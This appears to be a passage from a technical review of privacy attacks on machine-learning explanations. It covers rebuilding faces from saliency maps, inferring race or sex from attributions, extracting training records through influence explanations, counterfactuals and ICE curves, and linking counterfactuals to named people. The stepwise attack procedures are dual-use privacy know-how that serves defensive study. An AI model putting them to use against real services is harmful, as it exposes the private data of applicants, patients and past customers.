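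LRP's low ranking in the earlier study is harder to explain. LRP is a family of rules, some of which leave out the pixel's brightness in the lowest layer, so the two groups may have used different versions. They also used different tasks, with Zhao and colleagues basing their ranking on emotion recognition. A company can't tell how much its maps reveal just from knowing that they were made with LRP. It would have to check the formula its software uses or run the attack.

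Jeong and colleagues also tested a weakness in the original design. In the identity experiments, both halves of the data must show the same people, because the target model can only identify people from its own training data. The attack model had therefore trained on other photographs of its victims, and might have memorized their faces instead of learning to rebuild them. So they trained it on FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity photographs, after removing everyone who also appears in CelebA. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 21.5% to 20.9% with LRP and from 11.0% to 10.1% with Grad-CAM. An attacker doesn't need earlier photographs of the victim to rebuild a face, although identifying the rebuilt face still requires a labelled photograph.

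### Attacking a service that gives no explanation

Zhao and colleagues also attacked services that return only predictions. The attacker makes up for the missing map in four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on their own photographs and computes its Grad-CAM map for each one.
2. They send the same photographs to the real service and collect the predictions.
3. They train a network $g$ to produce the surrogate's map from the service's prediction.
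4. They train the image-building network to use the prediction together with the map that $g$ produces.

The loss for the third step is

$$L_E = \sum_{x \in X_{aux}} \big\| g(f(x)) - e_{\hat f}(x) \big\|^2$$

where $e_{\hat f}(x)$ is the map from the surrogate model $\hat f$. At the time of the attack, the attacker has only the victim's prediction. They put it through $g$ to get an artificial map and then build the face from both. This raised the re-identification accuracy by up to 2.15 times compared with the plain prediction-only attack, and the results were only slightly worse than with the service's real maps.

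The artificial map can produce this gain because the plain attack doesn't use everything in the prediction, even though a map calculated from the prediction contains no more information about the victim than the prediction does. With unlimited data and a perfect training procedure, a network would find the best reconstruction without any map. But a real network has to learn from limited data, about 12,000 photographs for CelebA, and the squared pixel error is a poor guide to which differences matter. The surrogate's maps give the network an easier intermediate goal, working out the rough layout before filling in the face. They also add what the surrogate learned in its own training.

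Part of the gain may come from the network rather than the maps, because the attack with the artificial map uses a larger and more elaborate network than the plain attack. Training the same large network without the maps would separate the two effects, but Zhao and colleagues report no such control.

One test they reported fits the information argument. When they computed the surrogate's map directly from the victim's photograph, which no real attacker could do, the reconstruction improved. That map contains new information about the photograph, unlike a map computed from the prediction.

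The surrogate attack needs no explanation from the service, so it is a fairer baseline than the plain attack for measuring how much real maps add to the leakage. If its 2.15-fold gain was measured on CelebA, as the 2.4-fold gain with real maps was, real maps improved on the surrogate attack by only about 12%. The published demonstrations of the surrogate attack are on identity and digit recognition, where the prediction already contains much of what the attacker wants. Six emotion scores contain far less, so a better attack on them probably could not replace the real map.

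Jeong and colleagues regard the surrogate attack as a model extraction problem and say that a service should defend against it by making its model harder to copy.

### Larger models and newer image generators

The 2021 attack is the only one of its kind in the review by Oksuz and colleagues, but image generation has improved greatly since 2021. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, have learned in detail what realistic pictures look like. Attackers have begun to use them for inversion, but two recent examples use data other than explanations.

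*DRAG* (2025) reconstructs images from the internal activations of CLIP-ViT-B/16, a widely used image model that is much deeper than the networks in the saliency-map experiments. Such activations can leak when a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the results to a server that runs the rest. The attack, which used a diffusion model trained only on pictures of bedrooms, scored 0.97 on a multi-scale version of SSIM for activations from the start of the network and 0.95 for those from layer 3. Recovery seems to get harder further into the network, since one competing method's score fell from 0.89 at the start to 0.69 at layer 6.

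These results apply most directly to the separate activation maps used to compute Grad-CAM, because those maps are also internal activations. They suggest that a service should not treat such maps as harmless just because its model is large. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary Grad-CAM map, which combines all the activation maps from the last convolutional layer into one.

*Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (2024) uses diffusion models to reconstruct private images from leaked gradients. Computers that train a model together exchange these gradients, which are taken with respect to the model's parameters. A gradient saliency map is taken with respect to the pixels and contains different information, so successful reconstruction from parameter gradients doesn't show that saliency maps are equally revealing.

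A diffusion model guided by a saliency map might produce much sharper faces than the 2021 attack. Sharper faces would not prove that more private information had leaked, because the model can invent a convincing face that belongs to nobody. Re-identification accuracy would therefore be a better measure of leakage than realism.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues tested transformers, deep networks with very coarse Grad-CAM maps, or medical images. An attacker who rebuilt a chest X-ray might want to match it to a named patient's record, or to find signs of a second illness that the hospital wasn't using the model to detect. A 16 by 16 map might be enough to show the outline of the lungs but not a small tumour, and we can't tell from the experiments on faces which of these details an attacker could recover.

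## Inferring one hidden attribute, and how this differs from reconstruction

Reconstruction estimates every field of a record, while attribute inference estimates only one, usually by choosing from a few possible values. For example, a landlord who finds a loan applicant's explanation report might want to know the applicant's race but not their income or debts.

### How the two attacks are related

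A successful reconstruction also gives the attacker the hidden attribute if the target model takes that attribute as an input. It won't contain an attribute that the developer removed before training. The attacker may still have to interpret the result. For example, the attack model of Luo and colleagues produces a number between 0 and 1 for every feature, so the attacker has to decide whether 0.6 in a yes-or-no field means yes.

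An attacker could also infer a whole record one field at a time, but the errors add up. If the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each of 14 fields right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is only about 23%. The guesses may also contradict one another, for instance by listing a woman as a "husband".

Attribute inference and reconstruction become the same attack when the attacker already knows every other attribute. In the warfarin study, inferring the genetic marker completed the patient's record if it was the only unknown. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which proposes a defence for people who query a model, notes that studies of attribute inference typically assume the attacker knows this much. Duddu and Boutet's 2022 attack on explanations doesn't need this knowledge, because their attack model takes only the explanation as input.

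Scores for attribute inference and reconstruction are not comparable. Suppose 90% of applicants have never been bankrupt, and an attacker who knows nothing about any of them always answers "never bankrupt". Scored as attribute inference, these answers are 90% accurate. Scored as reconstruction of a field coded 0 or 1, they have a mean absolute error of 0.1, about the same as Luo and colleagues' first attack achieved with 100 queries. But if a field's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker needs information about individual applicants to get the error down to 0.1, because the best guess without it, 0.5, has a mean error of 0.25.

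### Partial inversion or a separate attack?

The terms have overlapped from the start. Fredrikson and colleagues called their warfarin attack "model inversion" although it inferred only one attribute. *DeSIA* (2025), a study of attacks on published statistics, notes that the literature uses both names.

Oksuz and colleagues classify attribute inference as partial inversion because both attacks threaten private information about one person's input. For attacks on explanations, the methods are also nearly identical, and the attacker can switch from one attack to the other by changing what the attack model outputs.

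Attribute inference should be distinguished from reconstruction because the two need different evidence. Guessing alone often gets a yes-or-no attribute right. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which proposes a protected form of input data for machine learning, therefore tests separately whether an attacker can recover the full input and whether they can predict one sensitive attribute. According to the paper, the second test should measure how much the protected data adds to what population frequencies and ordinary statistical estimates already reveal. *Robust Privacy* distinguishes the two because attribute inference recovers only some of a person's attributes, but this is a weak reason because it only restates that the recovery is partial.

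"Partial inversion" is a fair description of inferring a hidden attribute when the model uses that attribute, because the attacker recovers part of the input. The term fits poorly when the developer has removed the attribute.

### The attack of Duddu and Boutet

Duddu and Boutet's attacker holds auxiliary records that include each person's race and sex. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the auxiliary records to the target model and collects the explanations. A surrogate model could supply them instead.
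2. They train an attack model to turn an explanation into the probability that the attribute has its "positive" value, such as white or male. This model is a small neural network for three of the datasets and a random forest for the fourth.
3. They choose a threshold above which they will answer "positive".
4. They run the attack model on the victim's explanation and apply the threshold.

The usual threshold is 0.5, but this works poorly when one value is much more common than the other. Duddu and Boutet instead try many thresholds on the auxiliary data and keep the one with the highest F1 score. The thresholds they chose ranged from 0.26 to 0.97.

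The F1 score combines two measures. If "white" is the positive value, precision is the share of people labelled white who are white, and recall is the share of white people whom the attack labels white. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The experiments use four public datasets:

- census records, with a model that predicts high income
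- the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Florida, with a model that predicts reoffending
- a survey of American law students, with a model that predicts first-year grades
- records of credit-card customers in Taiwan

Duddu and Boutet trained a neural network on 70% of each dataset, gave the attacker 15% and attacked the remaining 15%. They generated explanations with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the input. The study varied the explanation method but used one type of network, although Oksuz and colleagues describe it as covering four types of target model.

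In the first setting, the model takes race and sex as inputs, and the attacker sees the explanations of other people's queries. In the second, the developer has removed both attributes, and the attacker can submit records of their choice. Averaged over all datasets and explanation methods, the detailed F1 scores in the first setting are 0.93 for race and 0.86 for sex, though the paper's introduction gives 0.92 and 0.88. In the second setting, the averages are 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex.

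### Comparing the scores with guessing

These scores seem high, but an attacker can get a high F1 score without looking at any explanation. If a share $p$ of people have the positive value and the attacker always names it, precision is $p$ and recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If a fraction $p$ of people are positive, labelling everyone positive gives an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.82 at $p = 0.70$. Tuning the threshold to maximise F1 also leads the attacker to label everyone positive if the explanations contain no information. In that case, labelling a random fraction $q$ of people positive would give precision $p$ and recall $q$. The F1 score would then be $2pq/(p+q)$, which is highest when $q = 1$.

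The paper doesn't report this baseline, so we calculated the guessing scores below. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020), a study of fairness in classification, gives the shares for three rows: 86% of people in the census data are white, and 34% of COMPAS defendants are white and 81% male. The shares marked with an asterisk are estimates based on Duddu and Boutet's results, since an attack that labels nearly everyone positive has a precision close to $p$. The true share could be somewhat lower than the estimate, but not much higher. The other columns give Duddu and Boutet's F1 scores, with the range over the four explanation methods. They quote the prediction scores from Aalmoes and others, whose attack used only predictions.

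| Data and attribute | Share positive | Always guessing | Predictions, attribute removed | Explanations, attribute removed | Predictions, attribute used | Explanations, attribute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 86% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Census, sex | 66%* | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91–0.96 |
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.69 | 0.95–1.00 |
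| COMPAS, sex | 81% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Law school, race | 93%* | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Law school, sex | 55%* | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56–0.99 |
| Credit, "race" | 70%* | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Credit, sex | 60%* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73–0.74 |

In the COMPAS row for race, we assume that "white" is the positive value. Allana and colleagues coded it that way when they repeated the attack in 2025, following Duddu and Boutet's procedure.

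With the attribute removed, most of the scores are close to the guessing level or below it. Only the scores for sex in the census data and race in COMPAS are clearly above it. Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations expose removed attributes better than predictions do, but their figures support this only for the census data. In COMPAS, the attacks on explanations and predictions score about the same, and on the other two datasets the explanations at best match the predictions.

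A score near the guessing level doesn't prove that the explanations contain no information about the hidden attribute, because F1 doesn't count people correctly identified as having the other value. On census race with integrated gradients, recall was 0.97 and precision 0.90. If 86% of the people are white, the attack must have correctly identified roughly a third of the non-white people, whereas always guessing "white" would identify none. Exposure may well matter most to people in the minority, but a score based on the majority value largely hides their exposure.

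When the model used the attribute, the attack inferred race in the COMPAS data with a score of at least 0.95, compared with 0.51 for guessing and 0.69 for an attack using predictions. Its score for sex in the Census data was also well above both baselines. On the credit data, however, the attack was no better than guessing even though the model used the attributes. It is also unclear what "race" means in the credit data. *Fairway* (2020), a paper on fair machine-learning software, lists sex as that dataset's only protected attribute, and Allana and colleagues inferred age instead of race.

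### Why an attribute that the model uses is so exposed

Duddu and Boutet use the average record as the baseline for their explanations. If 81% of defendants are men and the data codes men as 1 and women as 0, the baseline value for sex is 0.81. A man is 0.19 above the baseline and a woman is 0.81 below it. Integrated gradients multiplies this difference by the average gradient for sex. If that gradient is 0.10, every man's attribution for sex is +0.019 and every woman's is −0.081, so an attacker can infer a defendant's sex from the sign alone.

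In a neural network the gradient differs from person to person, but the sign still reveals the attribute as long as the gradient doesn't switch between positive and negative. If it does switch, or if the model hardly uses the attribute, the signal becomes unreliable or disappears. This may be what happened with the credit data.

Duddu and Boutet tested this by giving the attack model only the hidden attribute's own attribution. The model inferred race in the COMPAS data from that one number with scores of 0.95 to 0.99. It inferred the sex of law students perfectly with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, while the attack on the full explanation scored only 0.56 and 0.67. The full explanation includes the same number, so the attack model had the information but failed to use it.

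SmoothGrad's score of 0.99 on both COMPAS attributes is harder to explain, because it averages gradients without multiplying them by the input and so shouldn't produce the sign pattern described above. Duddu and Boutet say that every method also returned a kind of error figure that plain gradients don't have, so they may have smoothed integrated gradients instead of plain ones. Allana and colleagues found SmoothGrad less revealing than integrated gradients on all four of their datasets.

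### How a removed attribute shows through

A model that never receives a person's sex may still use proxies, which are features that indicate it, such as a census entry listing someone as a husband. If the model uses that entry to predict income, the entry's attribution will differ between husbands and everyone else, and the attack model can learn to associate the difference with sex. Duddu and Boutet explain their results in the second setting this way.

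Proxies for a hidden attribute can be very strong. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) predicts people's sex from other information to audit models for bias. In the census data it uses, the marital status entries are "trivial predictors" of sex. The paper keeps marital status in the Taiwanese credit data because this is not true of the entries there.

How much the explanation contributes depends on what the attacker already has. Write $s$ for the removed attribute and $x$ for the record without it. The service computes the explanation $e(x)$ from $x$ and the model, and neither the model nor the calculation uses the person's value of $s$. For an attacker who knows $x$ and understands how $s$ relates to it in the population,

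$$P(s \mid x, e(x)) = P(s \mid x)$$

so the explanation adds nothing. This describes a colleague who fills in the victim's details, submits them and reads the explanation. They could have guessed the victim's race from those details without contacting the service. Someone who intercepts a report and doesn't know $x$ is in a different position, because the report reveals something about $x$ and, through it, something about $s$.

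Duddu and Boutet mix the two cases. Their second attacker can choose which record to submit, but their attack model receives only the explanation. They don't report how well the same attack model would do with the record itself.

Their test of combining sources has a similar gap. With the attribute removed, giving the attack model the prediction as well as the explanation lowered its F1 score for census sex from 0.82–0.85 to 0.63–0.70. The attack on predictions alone scored 0.80. Extra information can't harm an attacker who is free to ignore it, so the drop probably reflects poor training of the attack model. The added leakage calculated from these figures would be negative.

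### The imputation objection

Attribute inference has the same goal as imputation, the long-standing statistical practice of estimating missing values in a dataset from the fields that are present. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026), which covers attacks on released tables, therefore concludes that "every better imputer is a better attack". An attacker who can estimate the missing value equally well without the model has learned nothing from the model.

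Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested this on attacks that use a model's predictions. They compared them with an attacker who has data but no model. Given a person's known fields $v$, this attacker chooses the most probable value of the hidden attribute:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t_i} \Pr[t_i \mid v]$$

Jayaraman and Evans estimated the probabilities with a neural network trained on the attacker's own records. They used 1.7 million census records and 925,000 Texas hospital records, and trained target models on 50,000 of each.

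Always guessing the most common of the seven values for race in the census data was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. Two attacks that used only the model's confidence were right 6% of the time. The best attack was right 83% of the time, but it multiplied the model's confidence by the imputer's probability, so most of its success came from imputation.

Average accuracy can hide a few people whom an attack exposes badly, so Jayaraman and Evans also had each attacker pick the 100 patients out of 10,000 who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the percentage of those 100 who were Hispanic. Choosing at random would give 28%.

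| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Imputation and the model's predictions | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Imputation and access to the model's internals | 64 | 51 | 50 |

Predictions alone gave 28%, no better than chance. Combining them with imputation helped a little when the attacker had few records, though most such gains were within the margin of error. Access to the model's internals helped much more. An attacker with this access looked for the ten neurons whose activity best indicated Hispanic ethnicity. Even with 5,000 records, this attack exposed some Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. In a group of about 76 people rated as probably not Hispanic by imputation but very likely Hispanic by the neuron-based attack, about half were Hispanic.

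Jayaraman and Evans conclude that attacks on predictions rarely reveal anything that an attacker with good data couldn't impute. When attacks did reveal more, they mostly exploited patterns the model had learned about the population rather than details it had memorised about individuals. Jayaraman and Evans still regard this as a privacy risk if the attacker didn't already know those patterns.

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, apply a stricter standard. They argue that if 98% of construction workers are men, an attacker who always answers "male" predicts their sex with 98% accuracy but breaches nobody's privacy. By the same reasoning, they count the privacy loss in the warfarin study as the attack's 3-point advantage on patients in the training data, not its 22-point advantage over guessing, so they conclude that the original researchers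 misjudged the risk.

Their baseline suits questions about training data but not attacks on explanations, because the records Duddu and Boutet attacked were all outside the training data. For a query record, the useful comparison is with an attacker who has the same background knowledge but no explanation.

The objection is also weaker for explanations when the model uses the hidden attribute. Jayaraman and Evans's attacker doesn't have an output that the model computed from the victim's real record. Instead, the attacker fills in each possible value of the hidden attribute, submits the completed records and compares the answers. An explanation report is computed from the real record. If the model uses race, the victim's actual race went into the calculation, and population data can't replace that. The COMPAS results, where the score rose from about 0.65 to at least 0.95 once the model used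 race, fit this view. When the attribute is removed, the objection is much stronger, because the explanation can then reveal the attribute only through proxies.

### Are the correlations too low for this?

Duddu and Boutet acknowledge that the attack would not violate privacy if it merely used existing correlations between the hidden attribute and the other data. They argue that these correlations are low, so the model must have memorised private information. In the census data, they report a correlation of 0.01 between sex and income, and an average correlation of 0.00 between sex and the other features.

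An average like this can hide a strong proxy. After the usual preparation, the census data has about 80 columns, most of them yes-or-no indicators for single categories. If one column had a correlation of 0.6 with sex and the rest had none, the average would be less than 0.01. Positive and negative correlations also cancel out. Pearson's coefficient, the measure used here, detects only straight-line relationships between two quantities. Two features can each be uncorrelated with sex and still determine it in combination, and an attack model uses all the features together.

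The paper's own results show that the measure can miss a strong link between an attribute and its attribution. Under integrated gradients, race in the COMPAS data has an average correlation of −0.01 with its own attribution, calculated the same way, yet the attack inferred race from that attribution alone with a score of 0.99.

The correlations may also be wrong. Allana and colleagues report a correlation of 0.216 between sex and income in the same census data, more than twenty times Duddu and Boutet's figure. Duddu and Boutet also give a spread of ±0.02 around the average for the other features. If this is the standard deviation across 80 columns, no single column can have a correlation much above 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with how easily marital status predicts sex. Allana and colleagues still repeat the argument that the correlations are too low to explain the attack's success.

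Even if the figures were correct, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation. The people Duddu and Boutet targeted were not in the training data, so the model could not have memorised their race or sex. In the second setting, the training data excluded race and sex entirely. Any success there must come from a relationship between the removed attribute and the remaining features, as their account of proxies implies.

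### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The strength of the imputer a real attacker could build depends on their data. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) argue that Jayaraman and Evans's comparison favors imputation too much, because few outsiders have records that closely match a company's training data. They compared two attacks that use predictions and need no auxiliary data against imputers trained on matching and mismatched records.

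On the census data, the two attacks were right about 70% of the time, compared with 74% for an imputer with matching data and 65% for one with mismatched data. The attacker could identify vulnerable groups by varying the hidden attribute and observing how the model's confidence changed, and the attacks did better when focused on those groups. For the most exposed tenth of people, chosen by occupation, the attacks and the imputer with matching data both reached nearly 82%, while the imputer with mismatched data stayed at 65%. When the attacker chose the group by several features at once, the attacks reached 87% and the imputer with matching data 78%.

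A single correlation for a whole dataset can mislead. In the same study, the correlation between the hidden attribute and income was −0.44 overall, but it ranged from −0.17 to −0.55 across occupations. An attacker can focus on the occupations where it is strongest.

Kabir and colleagues attack training records through predictions, so their results don't show what explanations add. Allana and colleagues ran the closest recent test in 2025, repeating Duddu and Boutet's attack on models that use the sensitive attributes. They used integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME, and replaced the law-school data with hospital records of diabetic patients. The attack worked on the census, COMPAS and hospital data but, as in the original study, was closest to random guessing on the credit data. Between similar methods, SHAP revealed more than LIME, and integrated gradients revealed more than SmoothGrad.

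The target model in the hospital experiment was barely useful. It was right only 57% of the time about whether a patient would return to hospital, compared with 50% for guessing. Its explanations still exposed patients' gender and race, because the service calculates an explanation from the patient's record whether or not the model predicts well. Adding noise to the explanations cut the attack's success by up to 46 percentage points on this dataset, which is good evidence that the attack depended on them.

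Allana and colleagues compare their results with random guessing rather than with an imputer or with always naming the more common value. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing attribute inference with both the frequency of each value and what proxies reveal. Such a comparison would probably not overturn the main finding for models that use the attribute, because the scores on COMPAS are large. For models from which the developer has removed the attribute, however, value frequencies and proxies could account for most of the reported success.

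## Counterfactuals, example records, graphs and written explanations

The attacks on attributions and saliency maps reconstruct a record from the numbers it produced. Some explanations already contain a record, often someone else's. A refused loan applicant might receive the details of a past customer whose case influenced the decision, or of one whom the lender approved. Such explanations mainly put people in the training data at risk, rather than people who submit queries.

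### Explanations that show training records

A service can explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. A method by Koh and Liang measures the influence of a training record $x$ on a query $y$ as

$$I_y(x) = L(y, \theta_{-x}) - L(y, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\theta_{-x}$ for the parameters it would have after training without $x$, and $L$ for the model's error on the query. The service returns the $k$ records with the largest influence, positive or negative, and may add the influence values.

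Every record in such a reply comes from the training data, so an attacker who submits a record and gets it back knows for certain that the model was trained on it. Shokri and colleagues tested this on logistic regression models in the appendices to their paper on membership inference. With five records per reply, the service returned the submitted record for 21% of the training records in census data and 63% in hospital data. The researchers then asked how much of the training set an attacker could collect starting with none of it.

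After 1,000 random queries, each returning ten records, the attacker had only about 3% of the hospital records. A few unusual records, especially mislabelled ones, influence the model's decisions for almost any input, so the service keeps returning them.

The main attack looks for queries on which the records already found have no influence. Logistic regression bases its prediction on the sum $w \cdot y - b$. If training without $x$ would change the parameters to $w_x$ and $b_x$, then $x$ has no influence on any query that satisfies

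$$w \cdot y - b = w_x \cdot y - b_x$$

This is a single linear equation, so the queries that satisfy it form a flat slice of the input space with one dimension fewer, like a plane in a room. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker submits a random query and receives a training record.
2. They submit slight variations of the query and use the influence values in the replies to work out where that record's influence is zero.
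3. They choose the next query from that slice, where a different record must have the most influence.
4. They repeat the process within the slice. Each new record removes another dimension.

The attack stops when no dimensions are left, so it can recover only about as many records as the data has features.

| Data | Training records | Features | Share recovered | Records recovered (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
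| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 99.4% | 1,790 |
| Census | 2,000 | 104 | 4.6% | 91.5 |
| Hospital | 2,000 | 127 | 4.0% | 81.1 |

The near-complete recovery of the photographs depended on having more features than records, which is unusual in tables about people. The attack also used about as many queries per recovered record as there were features, which comes to roughly 3.7 million queries for the photographs and 9,500 for the census data.

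A simpler attack submits each returned record as the next query and doesn't need the influence values. It usually recovered only slightly more than the largest group of records that all lead to one another. With five records per reply, this group contained 167 of the 2,000 census records and 228 of the 2,000 hospital records. The attack could not reach most of the census records, because 1,568 of them did not appear in any other record's explanation. An attacker who could draw queries from the same population as the training data recovered much more than one who sent random queries, but those gains also levelled off.

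Shokri and colleagues kept the training sets small because the method must retrain the model once for every training record. They did test how training-set size affects the simplest attack, in which the attacker submits a record and checks whether it comes back. As the training set grew, this attack exposed a smaller share of the records but more records in total.

### Why some minorities were more exposed

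Shokri and colleagues also compared groups within each dataset. The table shows how often the service, when explaining the prediction for a training record, returned that same record as the most influential.

| Group | Share of the data | Returned, this group | Returned, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, in the dog and fish photographs | 0.6% | 64% | 16% |
| Hospital patients under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 33% |
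| Asian and Pacific Islander people, census | 3% | 21% | 10% |
| Black people, census | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| People aged 10 to 20, census | 5% | 0% | 10% |

A model learns common cases from many similar records, so leaving out one of them changes very little. An unusual record has few others like it, so the model's error on that record may rise sharply if it is left out of training. The record is then the best explanation of its own prediction.

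The exceptions fit this account. Of the 2,510 people under 20 in the census data, only three had a high income, and none of them was in any training set. The model could therefore predict a low income for every young person without relying on any particular record. A record seems to be exposed because the model can't predict it well from the other records, and this is more common in some minorities than in others.

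Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some of the groups are tiny. A training set of 2,000 hospital patients contains only about four children under 10. The figures also cover only the simplest attack, so they don't show which groups the two reconstruction attacks recovered.

### Linking a counterfactual to a person

Some counterfactual methods search the lender's data for a real customer who resembles the applicant but received the opposite decision. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, introduced the "explanation linkage attack", which becomes possible when a service uses real records in this way. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and shows them this record of an approved customer:

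| | Applicant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 44 | 47 |
| Home | A small town | The same town |
| Occupation | Nurse | Vet |
| Income | 52,000 | 55,000 |
| Debts | 14,000 | 9,000 |
| Past bankruptcy | No | Yes |

The record has no name on it, but the applicant knows that the town has only one 47-year-old vet. The applicant therefore learns the vet's income and debts, and that the vet was once bankrupt, without knowing anything about the model or doing any calculation. The attack works if details available elsewhere, here age, town and occupation, single out one customer.

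An attacker could also target a specific person. They could invent an application from a 47-year-old vet in that town, with debts high enough to be refused. If the real vet is one of the lender's approved customers, the vet's record is likely to be among the closest matches.

The success rate of linkage would depend on what outsiders know about a service's customers, so it would vary between services. Goethals and colleagues focus on a remedy, making each counterfactual fit at least $k$ people.

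### Synthetic counterfactuals

A service can avoid direct linkage by generating a synthetic counterfactual. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two such methods in its comparison, the gradient version of DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) and SCFE. Both adjust the applicant's own values until the decision changes. A third method, NICE, starts from the applicant's record and copies in values from the nearest real record with the opposite decision, one at a time, until the model's decision changes. The kd-tree version of DiCE returns a training record.

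The table shows the average number of training records that exactly matched each counterfactual. COMPAS contains criminal defendants' records, and HELOC contains applications for home-equity credit.

| Method | Census | Newer census | COMPAS | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, kd-tree | 1.22 | 1.01 | 3.45 | 0.81 |
| NICE | 0.76 | 0.11 | 3.02 | 0.00 |
| DiCE, gradient | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
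| SCFE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The averages can exceed one because several people may have identical records, which is common in COMPAS because it has only eight features. Duplicates give limited protection, since people who match on every field also share the private values. NICE often copied so many values that it reproduced somebody's complete record, but it almost never did so on HELOC, which has 23 features. The figure of 0.81 is puzzling because the kd-tree version should return only training records.

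Synthetic counterfactuals protect past customers from direct linkage, but they may expose the applicant. If a counterfactual changes only the applicant's debts, anyone who intercepts it can read the rest of the application. SCFE's counterfactuals were closer to the query than real records were on all four datasets, with an average distance of 0.43 against 1.09 on the older census data. The comparison is rough because the methods encode categories differently. Counterfactuals from the gradient version of DiCE were further from the query than real records were on three of the datasets, so a synthetic counterfactual isn't always a near copy of the query.

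This risk to the applicant has received less attention. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024), a paper on protecting people who ask for explanations, notes that earlier work focused on the institution's model and stored data. None of the four inversion studies in the review by Oksuz and colleagues tries to recover a query from an intercepted counterfactual.

Synthetic counterfactuals can also reveal who was in the training data. Babaei and colleagues studied an attacker who can't query the model but collects counterfactuals that the service gave to many users and obtains 500 other records from the same population. The attacker uses six existing attacks on synthetic data to score how likely a given person's record is to have been in the training set, for instance because the counterfactuals cluster unusually closely around it, and then combines the six scores.

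The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Random guessing scores 0.5. The combined attack scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on three of the datasets, whichever method produced the counterfactuals. On COMPAS it scored 0.60 to 0.69.

Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals leak more and that attacks on the two synthetic methods are close to guessing, but their COMPAS results contradict this. SCFE, one of the synthetic methods, had the highest score of all, 0.69, compared with 0.62 for real training records. COMPAS is the smallest dataset, and they suggest that models memorise more when trained on fewer records.

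The low scores for real records can also mislead. On the census data, the attack scored only 0.51 even though the service had returned complete training records. The score is an average over a sample of the training records, most of which the service had probably never returned. It therefore understates the exposure of customers whose records were returned.

### The Karlsruhe extraction tests

In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a training set an attacker can extract from explanations. They ran extraction tests on DiCE and individual conditional expectation (ICE), but could not construct an extraction attack on SHAP. The abstract describes a comparison of SHAP, LIME and DiCE, but the experiments don't include LIME.

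The experiments used census records and heart-disease records, each in three versions: with all features, with only the numeric ones, and with only the categorical ones. A decision tree, a random forest and a neural network were trained on each version. Testing two attacks on each model gave 36 combinations, and each was run ten times.

The attack on DiCE is simple because the researchers set DiCE to return only real training records, an option they say developers usually choose to keep counterfactuals realistic. The attacker makes up a plausible record, submits it and keeps whatever DiCE returns. Every record collected this way is real, so the setting guarantees the reported precision of 100%.

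The informative measure is recall, the share of the training set that the attacker collects. The researchers ran the attack once for every training record and pooled the results. They report that it succeeded in all 18 combinations but never reached full recall, because DiCE doesn't choose records that are far from any record of the opposite class. The exact recall appears only in charts. On ordinary computers, the attack took about ten minutes on average and about an hour at most. The paper doesn't make clear whether the queries were invented or were the training records. If they were the training records, the recall may overstate what an outsider could achieve.

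ICE is meant to describe the whole model. It draws one curve per training record for each feature, showing how the prediction for that record would change if only that feature changed. Suppose the curves for one heart patient include these predicted risks:

| Age | Risk | Cholesterol | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.22 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 220 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 260 | 0.44 |

All of a patient's curves must pass through the model's prediction for the patient's real record. The only risk that appears on both the age curve and the cholesterol curve is 0.37, so the patient is 50 and has a cholesterol level of 220. The attacker can work this out from the plots without access to the model.

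The attack fails if the shared prediction occurs more than once on a curve. The decision trees predicted only 0 or 1, so many ages gave the same prediction, and the attack recovered nothing from them. It had low recall on random forests and high recall on neural networks, whose predictions were nearly unique to each record. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows which curves on different plots belong to the same person. A published image with unlabelled lines might not show this.

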